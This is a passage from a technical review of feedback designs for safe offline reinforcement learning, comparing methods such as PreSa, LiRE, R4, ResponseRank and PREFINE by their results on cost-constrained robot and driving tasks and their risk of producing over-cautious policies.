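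|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.48 / 1.05 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.58 / 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.45 / 0.91 | 0.16 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.72 |
| 128 | 0.43 / 0.90 | −0.01 / 0.00 | 0.51 / 0.32 |

Longer segments slightly lower both reward and cost on average, as expected if they make more behaviour look unsafe. On DroneRun, though, the policy trained on 128-step segments was extremely over-cautious, incurring no cost but earning less reward than the worst recorded trajectory.

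These results don't contradict the exponential growth that Du and colleagues proved. Their labels are random, with a probability that flattens out for high totals, whereas the labels here follow exact limits. The proportional safety rule also keeps long segments from almost all being labeled unsafe.

### When labellers make mistakes

Random errors in the safety labels weaken the case for PreSa over Binary Alignment. Gong and colleagues tested both on four BulletGym tasks (BallRun, BallCircle, DroneRun and DroneCircle), and these are the averages:

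| Safety labels flipped | Binary Alignment | PreSa |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06 / 1.70 | 0.28 / 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.27 / 0.43 | 0.29 / 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.28 / 0.44 | 0.31 / 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.91 |

With 10% of the safety labels flipped, PreSa and Binary Alignment are practically tied. With 30% flipped, PreSa earns slightly more reward but exceeds the budget on two tasks, while Binary Alignment exceeds it on one. Gong and colleagues nevertheless state that PreSa consistently outperforms the baselines under noisy safety feedback.

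PreSa's costs rise, as expected, when more unsafe segments are labeled safe. Binary Alignment's improvement is odd, and the previous section doesn't fully explain it. If unstable training caused Binary Alignment's poor scores with perfect labels, part of PreSa's advantage in the 38-task table comes from that instability rather than from separating the feedback. Repeating the comparison on all 38 tasks with a few percent of the labels flipped would help settle this.

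Errors in the preferences have a different effect. When 10% of preferences are flipped, PreSa averages 0.22 / 0.32 and Binary Alignment averages 0.07 / 2.89. In PreSa, a wrong preference doesn't change the safety labels, but when both kinds of feedback are combined in one label, it can cause a good, safe segment to be labeled bad.

### The driving study with human labels

Gong and colleagues also directly compared separate and combined feedback from people, using a simulated intersection and U-turn. They recorded driving by policies trained with different cost functions, then had people label pairs of clips for task performance, safety and overall quality. PreSa learned from the task preferences and safety labels, while CPL learned from the overall preferences, which take both task performance and safety into account.

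People also judged trajectories from the resulting policies without knowing which method produced each one. Each entry gives task completion relative to PreSa, then the percentage of trajectories judged safe.

| Method | Intersection | U-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 1.00 / 87% | 1.00 / 83% | 1.00 / 85% |
| CPL, overall preferences | 0.95 / 80% | 0.87 / 73% | 0.91 / 77% |
| Safe-RLHF (CDT) | 0.92 / 70% | 0.82 / 55% | 0.87 / 63% |

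PreSa did best on both measures in both tasks, which is encouraging because the labels came from people rather than a formula. But the evaluation used only ten trajectories per method across three training seeds. If that means ten per seed, each method had 30 trajectories per task and 60 in total. (Most of the percentages fit a total of 30, though 55% doesn't, so several judgements per trajectory may have gone into it.)

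On that reading, PreSa had about 51 safe trajectories out of 60 and CPL about 46. The difference could easily be chance, since a standard 95% confidence interval for PreSa's advantage in safety runs from about −6 to +22 percentage points. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take around 350 trajectories per method. PreSa's advantage over Safe-RLHF (CDT) is more convincing, with an interval of about 7 to 38 points. Both intervals are too narrow if the three training runs differ much, because trajectories from the same policy aren't independent.

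PreSa also received more information from each pair, with one preference and two safety labels, while CPL had a single overall preference. A fairer test of separate questions would give both methods the same number of answers or the same amount of labelling time. Gong and colleagues also don't report how many people or labelled pairs were involved.

We can't tell from the study whether PreSa was over-cautious. PreSa's task completion is 1.00 by definition, and Gong and colleagues compare the learned policies with one another, not with the best safe driving in the recordings. They also state no limit on unsafe trajectories, so it is unclear whether 85% safe would be good enough.

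## Which other feedback designs keep return up?

A different kind of label might raise PreSa's return, though more labels of the same kind probably wouldn't. Ranked lists, sliders, ratings and signs of how strongly people prefer a clip give the learner more information about task performance. Another design uses safe and unsafe trajectories to correct a policy that already does the task well.

None of the four studies on task performance tested its policies against a safety limit. The studies show whether richer labels raise return, but we can only infer that richer labels would also raise the return of a policy that has to stay safe.

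### Ranked lists

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiRE, a method that builds a ranked list of clips. Labellers still say which of two clips is better or whether they are equal, but LiRE chooses the clips differently. The labeller compares each new clip with one in the middle of the list. If the new clip is better, the labeller next compares it with one in the middle of the upper half, and so on until the new clip has a place. Clips that the labeller judges equal share a place. In a list with seven places, a new clip needs at most three comparisons.

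The list then supplies comparisons that nobody had to make. If C ranks above B and B above A, C also ranks above A. On average, 100 comparisons gave a list of about 47 clips in nine distinct ranks, which yields about 1,130 pairs for training. Asking about 100 separate pairs yields only those 100 pairs, though they cover 200 clips. The extra pairs also indicate the size of the gaps between clips, because the reward model has to score C further above A than above B.

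LiRE makes a second change, to the Bradley–Terry formula. It uses the fitted returns themselves instead of their exponentials:

$$P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)=\frac{\hat R(\sigma^+)}{\hat R(\sigma^+)+\hat R(\sigma^-)}$$

Suppose four clips are ranked, and each is preferred to the one below it 75% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, their fitted returns rise in equal steps, for instance 0, 1.1, 2.2 and 3.3. Under LiRE's formula, each return is three times the one below, for instance 1, 3, 9 and 27, so the best clip stands out from the second-best far more than it does under Bradley–Terry.

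Adding a constant to every reward changes the new formula's predictions but not Bradley–Terry's. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the new formula's predictions unchanged. The formula also requires positive returns, so LiRE gives every step a reward above zero. That could cause over-caution in tasks where episodes end early. At the junction, a car that waits at the line would keep collecting a small reward, and the total would depend on how close to zero the learned reward for waiting is.

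Because of the survival instinct described earlier, Choi and colleagues avoided the popular D4RL datasets and recorded new ones from policies at many stages of training. They computed the labels from the true rewards, fitted a reward model and trained policies with IQL. These are the average success rates on eight simulated robot-arm tasks:

| Reward model fitted to | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
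|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, Bradley–Terry | 40% | 44% |
| Short partial rankings (SeqRank), LiRE's formula | 62% | 67% |
| LiRE | 75% | 83% |

With the true rewards, IQL succeeded 86% of the time. This isn't an upper limit, since on one of the button-pressing tasks LiRE succeeded 79% of the time with 500 comparisons, compared with 56% for the true rewards. LiRE did slightly worse than separate pairs on a sweeping task.

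Two other methods in the same test, IPL and DPPO, learn a policy from preferences without fitting a reward model. With 500 comparisons, IPL averaged 24% and DPPO 15%, well below the ordinary two-stage method. They are different methods from CPL and PreSa, but their results weaken the general argument that leaving out the reward model avoids errors.

Choi and colleagues also measured returns on three simulated walking robots, with 500 comparisons. Here they used LiRE's formula for the separate pairs too, so the difference in returns comes from the lists.

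| Task | True reward | Separate pairs | LiRE | Share of true-reward return kept by LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 158 | 54 | 99 | 63% |
| Walker | 840 | 677 | 822 | 98% |
| Humanoid | 251 | 84 | 104 | 41% |

The lists improved return on all three robots, but on two of them a lot was still missing.

On the arm tasks, the new formula accounts for part of the improvement. Choi and colleagues tested the lists and the formula separately. On three of the tasks (closing a box, turning a dial and pulling a lever), separate pairs with Bradley–Terry averaged 37% success. Lists alone raised this to 49%, the new formula alone to 53%, and both together to 75%. Longer lists also raised success on a button-pressing task, from 37% with separate pairs to 67% with lists of 100 comparisons and 78% with one list of 500.

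The labeller faces the same question as before, so each answer should take about the same effort. But each question now depends on the previous answer, so several people can't work on one list at once, although each could build their own. One mistake can also make many pairs wrong. If a clip belongs at the top of a 47-clip list and the labeller gets the first comparison wrong, the clip ends up in the lower half, and more than 20 of the resulting pairs are wrong.

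LiRE still coped well with random mistakes. On the lever task, it did better with 30% of its labels flipped than separate pairs did with none flipped. Systematic inconsistency could be harder to handle. Someone who cares about speed in one comparison and smoothness in the next may prefer C to B, B to A and A to C, and no ranked list can represent those preferences. In the only test with human feedback, one of the researchers made 200 comparisons for each method on a button-pressing task. LiRE succeeded 91% of the time and separate pairs 43%, both with the new formula.

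Lists might help most in finding the best safe behaviour. On BallRun at a budget of 10, only about 400 of 10,000 separate comparisons are between two safe segments. With lists of the same proportions as in Choi and colleagues' tests, 10,000 comparisons would produce about 4,500 such pairs. These would involve about 950 safe segments, compared with at most 800 in the 400 separate pairs, so the learner would know much more about how each one ranks. However, the lists would cover only about 4,700 segments in total, safe and unsafe, instead of 20,000. Someone would still have to mark each segment safe or unsafe, and the ranking would have to ignore safety.

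### Asking how much better

A more direct way to learn the size of a gap is to ask for it. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, gave people a slider between two robot trajectories. The middle means no preference, and the ends (−1 and 1) mean a strong preference for one or the other. Their model of the user sets the slider to

$$\psi=\frac{r(P)-r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

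where r(P) and r(Q) are the rewards of the two trajectories, δ is the largest gap between any two trajectories, and α is the share of that gap at which the person already pushes the slider to the end. If the largest gap is 40 points and α is 0.5, a gap of 5 points puts the slider at 5/20 = 0.25. An ordinary choice would only rule out the reward functions that favour the other trajectory. The slider rules out every reward function that gives a different gap, apart from an allowance for error.

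In a driving simulation, 20 well-chosen slider questions produced a learned reward closer to the true one than 20 questions with three options (one trajectory, the other, or about equal). The cosine similarity between the learned and true reward weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-option questions. The effect on behaviour was much smaller. The best trajectory under the learned reward earned 100% of the achievable reward with the slider and 97% with the three-option questions.

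Two studies with 18 and 14 people had a similar result. Participants taught a robot to serve a drink by answering ten questions per method. The slider answers allowed better predictions of what people would say about new pairs than the three-option answers did. But participants didn't rate the slider's final trajectories as significantly better or find the slider more expressive, and they found the three-option question easier.

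People are also imprecise with sliders. After pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues assumed an error with a standard deviation of 0.35 on the scale from −1 to 1. With that error, a person who means 0.25 would put the slider on the wrong side of zero about one time in five. Sliders record large differences between options more reliably, but those are also easy to learn from ordinary choices.

This problem was easier than offline policy learning because the reward was a weighted sum of a few known features and the robot chose among 120 prepared trajectories. The study is useful mainly because it shows that a better reward estimate doesn't always produce visibly better behaviour.

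### Rating one clip at a time

A comparison can't show that both clips are poor. This was a problem for Binary Alignment, where a five-metre crawl got a good label because the other clip showed no movement. With ratings, the labeller watches one clip and assigns it to a class such as "bad", "okay" or "good", so the crawl would get a low rating regardless of the other clip.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, propose a way to learn from such ratings, called R4. At each training step, the method draws one clip from each of the n classes, ranks the clips by their predicted return, and compares each rank with the human rating:

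$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left(\hat R_i-c_i\right)^2$$

Here R̂ is a clip's rank (above, it was the clip's return) and c is its rating, both counted from zero. Suppose three clips have ratings of 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model ranks the best clip highest but swaps the other two. The loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump between whole numbers and so provide no usable gradient for training, so R4 uses a smooth approximation.

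An earlier rating method, RbRL, pulls the predicted returns of all clips in a class towards the middle of a fixed range. R4 only requires better classes to have higher returns, so clips within a class can differ. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with error-free ratings and exact ranks, the reward functions that minimise R4's loss are exactly those that put the classes in the right order. These include the true reward, but the ratings cannot distinguish it from the others. For example, if "good" covers everything from 30 to 50 metres of progress, the ratings do not show that 50 is better than 30.

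That could matter a lot for safe behaviour. In a task like BallRun, where speed probably raises both reward and cost, the unsafe clips would fill the top classes and many safe ones would share the bottom class. The labels would then mark those safe clips as slow without ranking them by speed. R4 could make this worse because it merges the lowest classes when the agent improves during training, on the assumption that differences between poor clips no longer matter. If the slow clips are the safe ones, a safe learner needs those differences to choose among them.

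In every test, R4 trained the policy by trial and error in the simulator, even when the ratings came from a fixed set of recordings. With computed ratings, R4 learned faster than RbRL or reached a higher final return on each of three robot tasks. In a second test, R4 collected ratings during training, and its final return was significantly higher than those of RbRL and three preference methods on four of six tasks. All the methods received the same number of answers, but the preference methods used twice as many clips because each comparison involves two. R4 also had its own schedule for collecting ratings and its own way of picking clips, but it did about as well without them on two of three tasks.

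Eight people then rated 100 clips each for one or both of two simulated robots. They chose how many classes to use and used between 4 and 12. Some classes contained a single clip. People often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people care about things the true reward leaves out, though inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern. R4 fitted a separate reward model for each person, so it never had to combine ratings from people with different standards. R4 did better than RbRL on both robots and only slightly worse than it did with computed ratings.

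The participants found the work easy, with an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. They didn't do any comparisons, so the survey can't show whether rating is easier. Kharyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people found rating less demanding than comparing.

### Inferring how strong a preference is

People may reveal how strongly they prefer a clip without being asked an extra question, because they tend to answer faster and agree with each other more often when the choice is obvious. Under the Bradley–Terry model, four people comparing clips with returns of 10 and 9 would all agree only 29% of the time, but they would almost always agree if the returns were 10 and 2.

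Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use such signals without assuming that two seconds means the same thing for everyone. They sort comparisons into groups within which the signal should be meaningful, such as all answers from one person. In each group, the program ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking. For two comparisons, the training maximises

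$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}$$

where d₁ is the predicted gap in return for the stronger preference and d₂ is the gap for the weaker one. If the model predicts gaps of 2 and 1, this probability is 49%. If it predicts 1 and 2, so that the weaker preference has the larger gap, it is only 22%. With a single comparison in the group, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, so comparisons without a strength signal can stay in the dataset.

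Kaufmann and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 50 comparisons, error-free labels and simulated response times. With ordinary Bradley–Terry training, predicted and true gaps correlated at 0.53, which confirms that even error-free choices contain some information about the size of a gap. Adding response times raised the correlation to 0.67 and the share of new choices that the model predicted correctly from 78% to 82%.

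Real response times were useless. On a dataset of chatbot answers labelled by crowdworkers, the reward models had these scores on RewardBench 2, a separate test:

| Strength signal | Score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among four labellers | 55.6 |
| Labeller's own statement ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random | 47.7 |

Response times mostly reflected how long the texts were. They may also have included the time people spent on other questions about the same answers. Using clips of equal length would remove the effect of length, so response time might work better for driving clips, but nobody has shown this here.

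Using agreement between labels matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but every pair had four labels. A project starting from nothing would need 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 times as many judgements to get the same score as ordinary training with one label per pair, so the method is worth using mainly when the labels already exist. The agreement values also have to be fairly accurate. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled half of them, the method did worse than ordinary training unless they kept the rankings very short.

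The evidence for control tasks is weak. Kaufmann and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons on three simulated robots and a highway-merging task, and took the strength of each preference from the true returns, which no labeller could provide. The policies generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error. RewardBench 2 has a safety category, and agreement helped there, but that category tests how a reward model scores text and doesn't measure how often a policy breaks a limit.

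Agreement would also be hard to test with Gong and colleagues' error-free labels, because any number of simulated labellers would agree on everything.

### Correcting a policy that already does the task

The designs so far are meant to recover return that coarse labels would lose. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a policy that already has a high return and uses safety feedback to remove its unsafe behaviour. Its examples are driving and surgery, where an attempt can succeed overall and still include dangerous moments.

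The feedback consists of two sets of trajectories, a preferred set with high reward and low cost and a non-preferred set with high cost. The non-preferred set can be small, since examples of unsafe driving are hard to collect. In the tests, a program sorted the trajectories into these sets using their true rewards and costs.

Verma and colleagues describe this as learning from safe-over-unsafe pairs, but the training never compares a safe trajectory directly with an unsafe one. Doing so would require the same state in both, and recordings of continuous movement hardly ever contain the same state twice. PREFINE instead takes a recorded state, samples an action from the current policy, and compares it with the recorded action. Let a⁺ be the action to favour and a⁻ the one to avoid:

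$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}$$

Here π_ref is the starting policy. In a safe trajectory, a⁺ is the recorded action and a⁻ is the sampled one, and the loss is −log S(βΔ) − λ log π(a⁺|s), where S is the sigmoid. In an unsafe trajectory, a⁺ is the sampled action and a⁻ is the recorded one, and the loss is −log S(βΔ).

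The first part of the loss is CPL's loss applied to single actions. If a safe driver braked where the policy would accelerate, training makes braking more likely and accelerating less likely.

The sampled action isn't always worse than the safe driver's. The policy might have braked a little earlier, and PREFINE would still train it away from doing so. Verma and colleagues tried to measure such errors on two running robots over the first 200,000 training steps. The share of contradictory comparisons fell from about 70% to 62% on the cheetah and from 54% to 38% on the walker. These figures are hard to interpret because a comparison counts as contradictory when the recorded and sampled behaviour have different safety labels, which is the contrast the method relies on. If the figures do measure errors, most comparisons on the cheetah were still wrong after 200,000 steps.

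PREFINE also has the credit-assignment problem with unsafe trajectories. It treats every action in them as one to avoid, including those long before or after the danger, much as RLSF copies a segment's label to every state. This could lower returns, but the policy starts from competent behaviour, and the λ term keeps it cloning trajectories that are both safe and high in reward. When Verma and colleagues removed the cloning term, performance collapsed, which fits the earlier explanation for Binary Alignment's low return.

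The cloning term depends on someone knowing which safe trajectories have a high reward. Here, that information comes from the true returns, as do TraC's ranked labels. With safety labels alone, the preferred set would also include the trajectory of the driver who waited two minutes at the line.

On 12 DSRL tasks, Verma and colleagues report 60% to 92% fewer constraint violations and catastrophic failures, with the original policy's task performance intact. They also report that training takes about a tenth as long as it does for methods that estimate costs or match the data distribution. A percentage reduction doesn't establish safety, because a policy that starts at five times its cost budget is still at twice the budget after a 60% cut. The loss doesn't include the budget, which affects training only through how trajectories are sorted. Verma and colleagues say they prioritize keeping the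 reward over lowering the cost, which makes over-caution less likely but gives less assurance about safety.

### The designs side by side

The table adds three designs from earlier sections for comparison. Nobody has tested some of the designs against a safety limit, so their risk of over-caution is inferred from how the label works.

| Label | Information kept | Main risk of over-caution | Strength of evidence |
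|---|---|---|---|
| One good-or-bad label per clip (Binary Alignment) | Whether the clip was safe and also beat its partner | Most safe clips can get a bad label | 38 tasks with cost limits, but some scores improved when labels were wrong |
| Task preference plus safety label (PreSa) | Order within each pair, safety of each clip | Few pairs compare two safe clips | 38 tasks with cost limits and a small human study |
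| Signal at the first unsafe step | When the trouble started | Inferred costs may still fall on harmless steps | Fewer violations in driving and manipulation, over-caution unclear |
| Ranked list (LiRE) | Order among dozens of clips | Positive rewards at every step can favour waiting | Large gains in return on most tasks, one human labeller, no safety test |
| Slider | Rough size of each gap | Errors hide small differences between safe clips | Two small human studies, final behaviour not clearly better |
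| Rating in several classes (R4) | Absolute quality of each clip | Safe clips may all share the lowest class | Higher returns with online training, eight raters, no safety test |
| Choice plus agreement among labellers (ResponseRank) | Order and rough strength of each preference | Strong preferences for fast, unsafe clips may outweigh weak ones between safe clips | Good for judging text, weak for control, no test against a cost limit |
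| Safe and unsafe trajectories for an existing policy (PREFINE) | Which whole trajectories to imitate or avoid | Harmless actions in unsafe trajectories count as bad | 12 tasks with costs, true rewards and costs used for sorting |
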